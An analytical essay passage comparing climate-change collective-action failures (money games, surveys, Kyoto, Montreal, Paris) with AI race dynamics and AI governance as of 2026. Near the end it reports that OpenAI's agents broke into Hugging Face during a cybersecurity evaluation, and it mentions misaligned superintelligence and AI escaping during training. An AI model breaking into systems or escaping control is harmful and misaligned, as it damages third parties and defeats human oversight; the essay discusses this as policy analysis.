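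Opacity, overtrust and unclear responsibility together make this likely. For example, an official's software might recommend that she refuse a claim for disability benefits. She can't see how the software produced that recommendation, assumes it is more reliable than she is, and doesn't know whether she, her department or the supplier would have to answer for a mistake. She could easily approve the recommendation and move on to the next case.

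Gardiner's global and intergenerational storms are conflicts of interest between people, whereas Kaas's storm lies in how people relate to machines. The official can become complacent without a rival or a later generation to exploit. But a misaligned superintelligence could kill people who had never trusted it, and companies might race to build one while fully aware of the danger. Ending users' complacency would not stop that race. More transparent systems might help developers notice an unintended goal, but developers would still have to be willing to act on the discovery.

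The two subjects are closest in cases where humans gradually lose control. Kaas worries that people will lose meaningful control over what AI systems do. One benefits office would not make a whole society lose that control, but thousands of complacent ones might.

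## Experiments and surveys on paying to avert a shared danger

Gardiner's account of the storms depends partly on the claim that people will pay too little to prevent a harm when others will suffer it or when it will arrive late. Researchers have tested this with games played for real money, in which a small group loses something valuable unless its members show restraint or pay. Pollsters have also asked large numbers of people what they would pay and what they want governments to do.

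### When the players themselves are at risk

Many later games build on the one that Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players each received €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. If the fund reached €120, the players kept their remaining money, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the treatment.

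Ten groups played each version. Five reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one did at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent.

Each player who paid an equal share of the target gave €20 and had €20 left. If nobody paid anything, each player would keep an average of €4 at a 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Players facing the 10 per cent risk therefore did better by accepting the danger, so their failure to reach the target is weak evidence about whether they could cooperate. The troubling result is that half the groups facing a 90 per cent risk failed, even though paying their shares would have left everyone with five times as much as paying nothing.

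This is discouraging for the idea that AI developers will be careful because they share the danger. These players all shared it equally and would have suffered the loss at the end of the game. How large they thought the danger was also mattered a great deal, so two developers who care equally about staying alive may behave differently if one puts the risk at 10 per cent and the other at 90. (The break-even point of 50 per cent is specific to this game. People facing death would presumably pay to avoid a much smaller risk.)

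Talking seems to help groups avert a shared danger. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, a later, similar experiment, groups did better when members could tell one another how they felt about the group's prospects. This worked even in culturally mixed groups, though it had no effect on committed free riders.

### A threshold that nobody can locate

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, varied how much players knew about the danger. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and divided them into groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four treatments. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip earned €0.05 for each member of the group, but unless the group bought 150 chips,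 each member lost €15. Before buying, the players made nonbinding proposals for a group target and nonbinding pledges of how much they would each contribute.

In the second treatment, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In the fourth, both were uncertain. A spinning wheel determined the unknown values after everyone had paid.

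| What was uncertain | Average pledge (chips) | Average contribution (chips) | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.7 | 15.1 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 14.4 | 15.6 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 15.8 | 7.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 15.5 | 8.0 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold at which the disaster would begin, although they still made generous pledges. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not reduce cooperation.

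The prices explain why. When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, they were in a stag hunt, because a player who expected the others to buy 15 each could save €6 by dropping out but would then lose €15. When they didn't know the threshold, they were in a prisoner's dilemma. Each chip after the hundredth cut the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player. With the ordinary return added, a chip was worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the whole group, but it cost the buyer €1.

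Groups can succeed even when some uncertainty about the threshold remains. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and fail when it was wide, and a further experiment strongly supported this prediction. With the 2012 prices, the range would have to shrink from 100 chips to about 16 before players had a selfish reason to buy the last chip.

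AI looks more like the treatments that failed. Nobody knows how capable a system would have to be before its developers could lose control of it, and some experts doubt that there is any such threshold. Toby Ord's hope that the danger will become visible as systems improve would therefore be best founded if the evidence showed roughly where the threshold lay. Learning more about how terrible a catastrophe would be might change very little. (Barrett and Dannenberg don't discuss AI, but they told their players nothing about climate change and say the results apply to other dangerous thresholds.)

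### When the reward goes to someone else

In both of those experiments the players collected their money promptly. Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, tested what happens when the reward for cooperating comes later. They kept the groups of six, the €40 and the €120 target, but added a reward of €45 per player for groups that reached it. Some groups would get this reward the next day and others after seven weeks. For the remaining groups, the researchers would spend it on planting oak trees, which would benefit the climate decades later but not the players personally.

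None of the 11 groups in the oak-tree treatment reached the target. The delay of seven weeks had a weaker effect.

The oak trees changed who received the reward as well as when it arrived. A player who paid €20 in a successful group ended up with €65 if the reward was hers, but only €20 if it went into trees. A player who paid nothing kept €40. Completely selfish people would have given nothing to the trees, yet Jacquet (2013), in *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*, recalls that many players invested at first and that one group got as far as €116. She finds this promising because the players were anonymous and could not reward or punish one another. Her co-author Jochem Marotzke was less hopeful in a press release, *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013). He thought climate protection would work only if the people making the effort also got a short-term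 material benefit.

The seven-week delay had a weaker effect than the oak trees, so people may mind waiting for a benefit less than they mind giving it to strangers. If so, an AI catastrophe expected within a few years would be closer to the seven-week treatment, since the people who paid to prevent it would be saving themselves. A gradual loss of control that took sixty years would be closer to the oak-tree treatment, in which the benefit went to strangers.

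### What one group leaves for the next

Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, ran the experiment closest to Gardiner's Pure Intergenerational Problem. Five players formed a generation and shared a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next generation. If they took more, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow. Later generations could not repay or punish earlier ones, so each player earned most by taking 20.

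Hauser and colleagues found that 68 per cent of participants took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but in most groups a minority of heavy takers emptied the pool. Of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation, only four were still full for that generation, two for the third and none for the fourth.

The researchers then started 20 new pools and had each generation vote. Every player proposed an amount, and all five received the median proposal. All 20 pools survived until the game ended. A selfish majority would have voted to empty them, so the rule worked only because most players wanted to leave something for later generations.

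Suppose that players act independently and that 68 per cent of them are willing to stop at 10 units while the rest take 20. Only about 15 per cent of groups contain five restrained players, but 81 per cent contain at least three, which is enough to win a vote. Voting could therefore have saved most pools even if no one had changed their mind. The share of restrained players also rose to 88 per cent, so voting apparently did change some minds. Hauser and colleagues think that, with voting, people who cared about later groups no longer feared that others would make their sacrifice pointless.

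A vote that bound only three of the five players did much worse than one that bound all five. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 84 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5 per cent when it bound three. The researchers liken the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol. An agreement among three of five frontier developers would have the same weakness if either of the other two could cause a catastrophe alone.

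Voting also became less reliable when restraint meant giving up more. The researchers estimate that a pool's chance of survival would fall by about 15 percentage points if the amount a generation could safely take were 40 units instead of 50, but by only about 5 points if the chance of a further generation were 10 points lower. If people vote on AI in the same way, the size of the benefits they would have to give up could matter more than doubts about whether there will be a later generation. That is worrying if the benefits are anywhere near as large as Jones and Bostrom suppose.

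The game makes generosity fairly easy. Players gave up windfall money rather than heating or a job, and they knew exactly how much they could safely take. The damage also came all at once, whereas carbon builds up over generations.

### People playing an AI race

None of these games has a winner. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people compete for a prize. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, of whom 340 finished. The players worked in pairs, each playing a company, and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round:

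1. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.
2. Unsafe also paid more at once. A player earned 2.4 for choosing Unsafe against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for choosing Safe.
3. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine.
4. The leader won a prize of 100, or the two players split it if they tied.
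5. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A player who lost the race faced no such risk.

The rules give these average earnings to players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
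|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At 10 per cent there is hardly a dilemma, because two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones. At 60 and 90 per cent the table has the form of a stag hunt. (Players could also switch between rounds, which allows for subtler strategies.)

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions in advance, and both failed. People chose Unsafe about as often at 90 per cent as at 60, and their general taste for risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 per cent treatment later. Players in it chose Unsafe somewhat more often than players in the other two. (A caption in the paper puts this the other way round, but the test statistics and the discussion agree on the direction.)

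The more interesting results come from analyses the researchers had not planned. In one, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This effect was weaker in the type of analysis they had registered in advance, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. In the simplest analysis that includes race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Being behind predicts recklessness only in a more complicated analysis, and only for rounds after both players had chosen Safe. Even then, the result depends on whether the analysis accounts for each player's first move. So the experiment better supports the idea that people match a reckless rival than the idea that they panic when they fall behind. Fernández Domingos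 and Han warn that these associations may not be causal. The Future of Life Institute funded Han's work.

In a stag hunt, we would expect players who don't trust each other to match what the others do. If developers behave the same way, the rest could copy one company's visible shortcut, and proof that rivals were being careful could do more good than another warning about the danger.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race. They found that a model could recite the rules and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its likely earnings, and that describing the same game differently could change its choices. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for human players for now.

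### What small groups can show about AI

Critics' objection that six students in a climate game can't represent billions of people carries less weight for AI, which has only a few frontier developers. The experiments also suggest that small groups can still fail. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, two of the 20 groups that knew the threshold failed, each because a single member broke a pledge.

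How the players were selected is a bigger problem for applying these games to AI than how many there were. The researchers assigned people to the games, whereas AI developers chose to enter the field. If the people most worried about AI refuse to build it, heavy takers may be overrepresented among the remaining companies, and the figure of 68 per cent would be too optimistic. But some developers say they entered the field because they were worried, so selection could have the opposite effect.

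None of these experiments combines a prize for the winner with a disaster for everyone, as the 2013 race model does. In the climate games, all the players share the loss, but there is no prize for winning. The AI race game has a prize, but a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether the threat of a shared catastrophe would restrain people who are competing for something they badly want. No ethics committee could allow stakes like those of a real catastrophe either, and higher stakes might make people more careful or make the prize more tempting.

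Role-playing exercises capture more of the politics. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, in which participants act as leaders of states and AI companies. But the players come mostly from the United States and Europe and feel much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. The organisers aren't sure that even confident players portray these leaders accurately. Such exercises can suggest how a negotiation might go wrong, but they can't show how often the Chinese government would cheat on an agreement.

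### What people say they would pay for the climate

Surveys reach far more people than laboratory experiments, but respondents don't have to pay what they say they would. The largest survey on this subject is by Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*. They asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would contribute 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 69 per cent said yes. They also asked respondents to guess how many out of 100 people in their country would say yes, and the average guess was 43, which is 26 too low.

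Underestimating how many others would pay could do harm. Many people cooperate only if they expect others to, so someone who would gladly pay if they thought 69 percent of people would too may refuse if they think only 43 percent would. If so, correcting the mistake would be easy compared with changing anyone's values.

Many people in the survey said they would pay for the climate, while all 11 of Jacquet's oak-tree groups failed. Both results could be accurate, because the survey asked for a hundredth of people's income and the players needed to give up half of their money. Most people may care about the future enough to make a small sacrifice for it, but not a large one.

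### Public opinion on AI

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 US adults. Fifty per cent said they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and 10 per cent said they were more excited than concerned.

Many people also expect to suffer the harm themselves. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which Pew published in April 2025, reports an August 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults. Of these, 43 per cent thought AI was more likely to harm them personally, and 24 per cent thought it was more likely to benefit them. But someone who fears losing a job to AI would give the same answer as someone who fears extinction, so we can learn little from the survey about how many people expect a catastrophe in their lifetime.

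Support for slowing down is also high. Roussel and colleagues cite about 60 per cent support for the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. In the institute's own survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64 per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development without regulation. The institute has an obvious interest in that result, and "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to agree with.

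Survey questions about AI policy often omit the policy's drawbacks. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and with a proposal for a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans. Neither mentions more expensive services, slower medical progress or the chance that another country will continue anyway. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question that does mention a drawback, though it isn't specifically about AI. It asks whether the respondent's country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces [country]'s national sovereignty".

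### Indifference or a lack of means

Most of Hauser's participants wanted to save some of the pool for strangers, and they failed only when they had no way to restrain the minority. Barrett and Dannenberg's students cooperated almost perfectly once they knew how much they had to contribute to avert the danger. These results favour the view that people lack the means to act together over the view that they are indifferent to the future. Andre and colleagues also found in their survey that people underestimate how many others are willing to contribute.

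Indifference still seems to play some part when the cost is high and all the benefit goes to others, as with the oak trees. It should therefore be a smaller obstacle for AI than for climate change if the harm from AI is likely to come soon. Doubt about the danger is probably a bigger obstacle. In Milinski's game, no group paid enough to remove a 10 per cent risk, and a binding vote would not have helped players who had good reason to think the risk was worth taking.

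A poll could help distinguish between these explanations. Pollsters could ask people whether they would accept a pause in AI development that cost them 1 per cent of their income, then ask again, supposing that inspectors could ensure every other country paused too. If support were much higher the second time, that would suggest mistrust is the main problem.

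## The record of climate agreements and AI governance

Groups in the experiments usually protected what they shared once they could bind every member. Governments have looked for a way to bind one another on climate since the early 1990s, and have discussed catastrophic risks from AI since 2023. Nearly every country has joined the climate treaties, but emissions are much higher than when the talks began. The AI talks have produced far less international law, though they started before most businesses used the technology.

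### Climate treaties and emissions

Governments set up the IPCC in 1988 to review climate research, but gave it no power over what they did. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, they agreed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The treaty is binding but sets no binding limit on emissions. Developed countries promised only to aim for 1990 levels by 2000, and Gardiner recalls that this voluntary approach quickly failed.

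The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 bound developed countries to cut their emissions by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States, then the largest emitter, withdrew in 2001, and the treaty took effect only in 2005. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, with a penalty of 30 per cent added. Canada left the treaty because it was going to miss its target by a wide margin, and nobody could stop it from leaving.

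Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country must submit a climate pledge and renew it every five years. But each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

| Year | Step | Binding limit on emissions | Fossil CO₂ that year (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | IPCC | None | 22 |
| 1992 | Framework Convention | None | 22 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | Developed countries only, in force from 2005 | 24 |
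| 2015 | Paris Agreement | None; each country sets its own target | 35 |
| 2024 | Paris Agreement in operation | None | 38 |

The emissions figures are rounded from the Global Carbon Project's estimates. Citing the UN Environment Programme, Gardiner reports that total greenhouse gas emissions reached a record in 2024, 2.3 per cent above the year before. Of the six largest emitters, only the European Union reduced its emissions.

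### Are weak agreements first steps or substitutes for action?

After negotiators rescued Kyoto in 2001, the EU's environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, said they could "look our children in the eye and be proud". Gardiner replied in *The Global Warming Tragedy and the Dangerous Illusion of the Kyoto Protocol* (2004) that the treaty was much too weak. He thought it was at best a prudent wait-and-see policy for people already alive. He notes that the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, praised the Paris Agreement in 2015 in almost the same words as Wallström.

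Gardiner now calls such agreements shadow solutions, meaning proposals that are presented as solving the real problem but serve those with influence over policy. He had distinguished between protecting only present citizens and protecting future ones too, and he adds a third possibility, that leaders are thinking only of themselves and the next few elections.

The idea of shadow solutions makes Gardiner's account rather hard to refute. In 2011 he predicted that a selfish generation would do more to cut emissions as it aged and the danger grew, so modest progress fits his theory as well as no progress does. He accepts that enough progress of the right kind would count against his theory, but people could easily disagree about how much is enough.

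Defenders of the Paris Agreement point to lower forecasts of warming. *Why climate multilateralism still matters*, an opinion piece in the newspaper Inquirer, says the world was heading for 4°C of warming before the 2015 conference and is now heading for 2.3 to 2.5°C. Gardiner objects that governments may reverse the policies behind these forecasts, and that countries often pledge what they were going to do anyway. He compares the treaty's defenders to a coach who promised to win everything and, with no chance of making the playoffs, claims credit for beating a couple of weak teams.

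The fall in projected warming from 4°C to 2.5°C matters enormously, even if it is far from enough. But Gardiner is right that the Paris Agreement may not have caused it. Solar panels became far cheaper, partly because a few governments subsidised them long before 2015, and the lower price gave countries that would never have made a sacrifice for the climate a reason to buy them.

The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre gave a more hopeful reading of Kyoto in *Global Warming* (2004), a reply to Gardiner. She expected successful cooperation to start with steps that looked trivial but set up the scientific and institutional machinery for larger ones. She also thought earlier agreements on slow-moving problems showed that people are less narrowly selfish than game theory assumes. One of her examples was the ozone layer, where cooperation had already developed much as she described.

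### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the 1970s chemists realised that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. At first it required only a 50 per cent cut in the main CFCs by the end of the century. Members tightened this to a complete phase-out in 1990, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. They have since eliminated nearly 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controls.

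Few companies made CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Governments that wanted to control production therefore knew which factories to regulate. DuPont and its rivals also expected to sell the replacements, so a ban threatened their CFC sales more than their overall business.

The treaty changed incentives for countries as well. Members banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. The United States, the most important producer, may not have faced a prisoner's dilemma at all. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to Americans, mostly from avoiding skin cancer, far exceeded the costs, so PD2, the claim that each party prefers not to restrain itself whatever others do, was probably false of the United States.

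AI resembles the ozone problem in the two respects where it differs most from climate change, the small number of producers and the danger to the producers themselves. The supply of specialised chips is also concentrated in a few companies, which would make it easier to restrict. (These parallels are not DeSombre's, who wrote about the environment.)

The big difference between CFCs and AI is that CFCs have good substitutes. A refrigerator works about as well without them, but nobody knows how to make a system with all the abilities of a dangerous AI and none of the danger. Clean energy has often become economically superior to dirty energy, but Steve Newman, in *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023), thinks safe AI is unlikely to gain the same advantage over unsafe AI. CFCs also gave no country a military advantage, so a state that gave them up didn't have to worry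 about being dominated by a rival that kept them.

Members of the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to bring outsiders into a system of shared restraint. Trade restrictions on AI already exist, but the United States has limited China's access to advanced chips in order to stay ahead. A country restricted in this way has a reason to build its own supply, and it can't end the restrictions by agreeing to limit its AI development.

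### What governments have done about AI

The table covers the main steps that governments had taken by early October 2026.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Does it limit catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI summits | Nobody | Nobody | No |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Nobody | Nobody | No, though the panel may clarify it |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | European Commission | Partly, through duties to assess and reduce risks |
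| California and New York laws | Large frontier developers | State authorities | Partly, mainly through disclosure |
| White House accord | Nobody in law; six companies signed | Nobody | Only if the companies keep their word |
| US–China dialogue | Nobody | Nobody | No, though it may help in an emergency |

The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi put less emphasis on danger. The name changed from AI Safety Summit in Britain to AI Action Summit in France and AI Impact Summit in India. In Paris, in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, though it was non-binding.

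*After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) compared the Paris AI summit with the annual climate conferences and observed that the climate commitments made in the same city had failed to avert warming. AI summits lack even the treaty and permanent secretariat that support the climate conferences, so each host can change the agenda.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The London think tank Chatham House credits the UN with considerable effort but points out that it can't override sovereign states on technology. Because the UN works by consensus, any agreement may be limited to what the least willing member will accept.

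#### The EU AI Act

The strongest legal powers are in Europe. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train counts as a possible source of "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, run its own tests, fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

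These duties took effect in August 2025. Governments later delayed the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay is a sign of weaker political support for regulation, but it has little direct effect on the risk of losing control of a frontier model.

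A more serious gap is that the Act mainly applies once a company offers a model in Europe. If a system escaped while its developer was training it in Texas, the Commission's power to withdraw it from the market would be useless. Military systems are exempt. Chatham House also stresses that the code of practice telling companies how to meet their duties is non-binding and open to political pressure. The duties themselves are legally binding whether or not a company signs the code.

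#### American laws and the White House accord

Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, follow those plans and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) that developers must register from November 2026.

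Neither state decides how much risk is acceptable. A company largely writes its own safety plan, and the law then requires the company to follow it. This is a bit like the Paris Agreement, where each country chooses its own target, except that a court can punish a company that doesn't follow its plan. But a fine of $1 million means little to a company that spends billions. Chatham House also notes that President Trump has tried to stop individual states from regulating AI at all.

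On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

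Gardiner has not written about the accord, but his idea of a shadow solution fits it fairly well. The companies can say they have accepted oversight and the government can claim a success, but nobody has to stop doing anything. DeSombre's argument might also apply, because outside auditors could collect the evidence that a later law would need. One way to tell which reading is right is to see what happens when an auditor reports a serious failure. If the company can carry on and the public never finds out, the accord does not restrain the company.

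#### The United States and China

Four days before the accord, the US government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China on superintelligence (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November. The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but neither country has agreed to slow AI development.

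Chatham House judged binding cooperation between the United States and China almost impossible under current conditions. It argues that the United States sees no gain in a treaty that would constrain it, because it hosts many of the leading AI companies and can regulate them at home if it wants to. China, it says, can't accept inspections that would expose its training methods or confidential model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

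On this account, the obstacle to an agreement is a lack of interest in the United States and something closer to mistrust in China. Better inspection methods might satisfy China, for example by confirming how much computing power a company had used without revealing its model. They would not persuade an American government that preferred to win, because PD1 does not hold for such a government.

### How long binding rules took

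Science advisers warned the White House about carbon dioxide in 1965. The first binding international limits on emissions took effect under the Kyoto Protocol in 2005, forty years after that warning and fifteen years after the IPCC's first report in 1990. The US National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger to the ozone layer in 1976, and the Montreal Protocol took effect thirteen years later, in 1989.

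The EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect only 21 months after the Bletchley declaration, but that interval overstates the speed of AI governance. The EU had proposed its law in 2021, largely with other problems in mind, and added the rules for general-purpose models during the legislative process. A regional law that requires companies to manage risk is also a weaker achievement than an international limit on dangerous AI. No such limit exists yet, so the time taken to reach one can't be compared with Kyoto and Montreal.

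If a binding AI treaty took as long as the ozone treaty did, counting from the 2023 Bletchley summit, it would arrive in 2036. That would be too late if the shorter forecasts for advanced AI are right.

### How much economies depended on the technology

Fossil fuels supplied more than four-fifths of the world's energy when governments signed the 1992 convention, and Gardiner counts this dependence among the main obstacles to agreement.

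AI was much less important in 2023. In September of that year, fewer than 4 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used it to produce goods or services. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share had reached 22 per cent by 2026, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. The Census Bureau broadened its question after the 2023 figure, so only the last two are comparable.

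Investment has grown even faster than use. Chatham House cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. After that year's first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put planned spending by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at about $725 billion, more than 2 per cent of American GDP. By comparison, the EU set aside about €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

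Dependence on AI is much lower than dependence on fossil fuels was in 1992, but lenders, shareholders and chip suppliers already have a great deal to lose from a slowdown. Investors could resist regulation well before ordinary businesses come to depend on AI. The technology industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman discusses an older version of this problem in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*. David Collingridge observed half a century ago that a new technology is easiest to control when we know least about the harm it might do, and that by the time we know, control has become slow and expensive. Climate negotiators were already at that late stage when they started. AI negotiators started earlier, when less was known about the harm, but they are moving towards the same stage. Waiting would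 bring them better evidence, but it would also strengthen the opposition to control.

### What writers on AI have learned from climate

Chesterman cites climate change as the prime example of governments failing at collective action. He concludes that those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing it, and that those with the most interest have the least power. Companies want to release products, and states fear driving innovation elsewhere. In 2021 he proposed an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which shares the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology with countries that promise not to build weapons.

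He worries that international organisations rarely give companies a seat, although companies now dominate AI. This may matter less than he thinks. Under the Montreal Protocol, DuPont had to stop making CFCs even though it was not a party to the treaty, because its government was. An AI treaty could work the same way if the United States and China wanted it to.

#### Patience or urgency

Newman recommends patience. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in the 1970s as in 2023, and a policy that depended on them then would have been hopeless. Over the following decades, campaigners built organisations and won politicians' trust, so they had policies ready when the technology became cheap. He thinks people working on AI safety should do the same and look for early victories, even small ones.

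His most useful point is that new technology can make rules politically possible that weren't before, as the examples of solar power and ozone both suggest. For AI, a cheap way of checking that nobody was secretly training a forbidden model would probably do more for a treaty than another declaration of principle. His confidence about climate looks premature, though. He wrote in 2023 that the tide was turning and that demand for fossil fuels was approaching a permanent decline, but emissions reached a record in 2024.

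A patient approach also depends on having enough time. Newman expected the really serious risks from AI to come in the medium and long term, but acknowledged that AI would probably move faster than climate change and that regulation might have to slow AI down. A 2026 article in Resources, the magazine of the American research institute Resources for the Future, puts more emphasis on speed. It describes AI as "like climate change on steroids" because the danger is also global and possibly irreversible but could arrive within years.

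The article borrows the climate economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even a small chance of catastrophic warming justifies strong policy. This seems right, but climate economists have made that argument for years without getting the policies they wanted. By the article's own account, carbon prices and many other good ideas are going unused. Its other lessons are about winning consent, such as making sure that towns with data centres share the benefits, investing AI revenue in a public fund and planning for workers who lose their jobs. These measures might reduce opposition to AI itself as much as opposition to regulating it, so they could either raise or lower catastrophic risk.

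#### Whether a disaster would help

Many people expect governments to act only after a disaster. Chatham House thinks durable rules may emerge only from a crisis, and Chesterman recalls that diplomats negotiated the International Atomic Energy Agency while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still fresh.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate campaigner, argues that Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the Pakistani floods of 2022 did not lead to action in proportion to the problem. It adopts the writer Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to put into practice, all at the same time. AI governance has plenty of ideas but, according to the essay, no broad movement yet.

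A partial test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The essay describes the reaction as shock, then the counterargument that developers had deliberately switched off the safeguards for a test, then fading interest. The White House accord came about eleven weeks after the attack. It is hard to know whether the attack contributed to the accord, but if it did, a fairly alarming event led to an unenforceable promise.

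A worse incident might lead to stronger rules, but relying on one is extremely risky. Governments could learn from Hiroshima because most of the world survived it, but they couldn't use the lessons of an AI accident that came after the point of no return.

The same essay argues that climate campaigners were mostly wrong about China, which helped to wreck the Copenhagen climate talks in 2009 but now makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. This is a good reason not to treat China as a permanent opponent of AI agreements. But building solar panels made China money and reduced its dependence on foreign fuel, so the example shows a country following its interests more than making a sacrifice. The essay also says that restraint is harder to argue for with AI, because AI might help cure cancer, a benefit nobody expected from fossil fuels.

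### Would an IPCC for AI help?

Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, calls for an Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The panel would report perhaps every six months, develop shared tests and definitions of dangerous capabilities, and protect researchers who raise the alarm. He calls the IPCC humanity's most successful institutional response to a complex global risk. That description fits the Montreal Protocol much better, because fossil emissions have risen by about 70 per cent since the IPCC began.

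The UN panel already provides part of what Chatonsky wants, because the United Nations sponsors it and its members serve as independent experts. It lacks the testing facilities and the fast schedule, but could presumably have both if governments paid for them.

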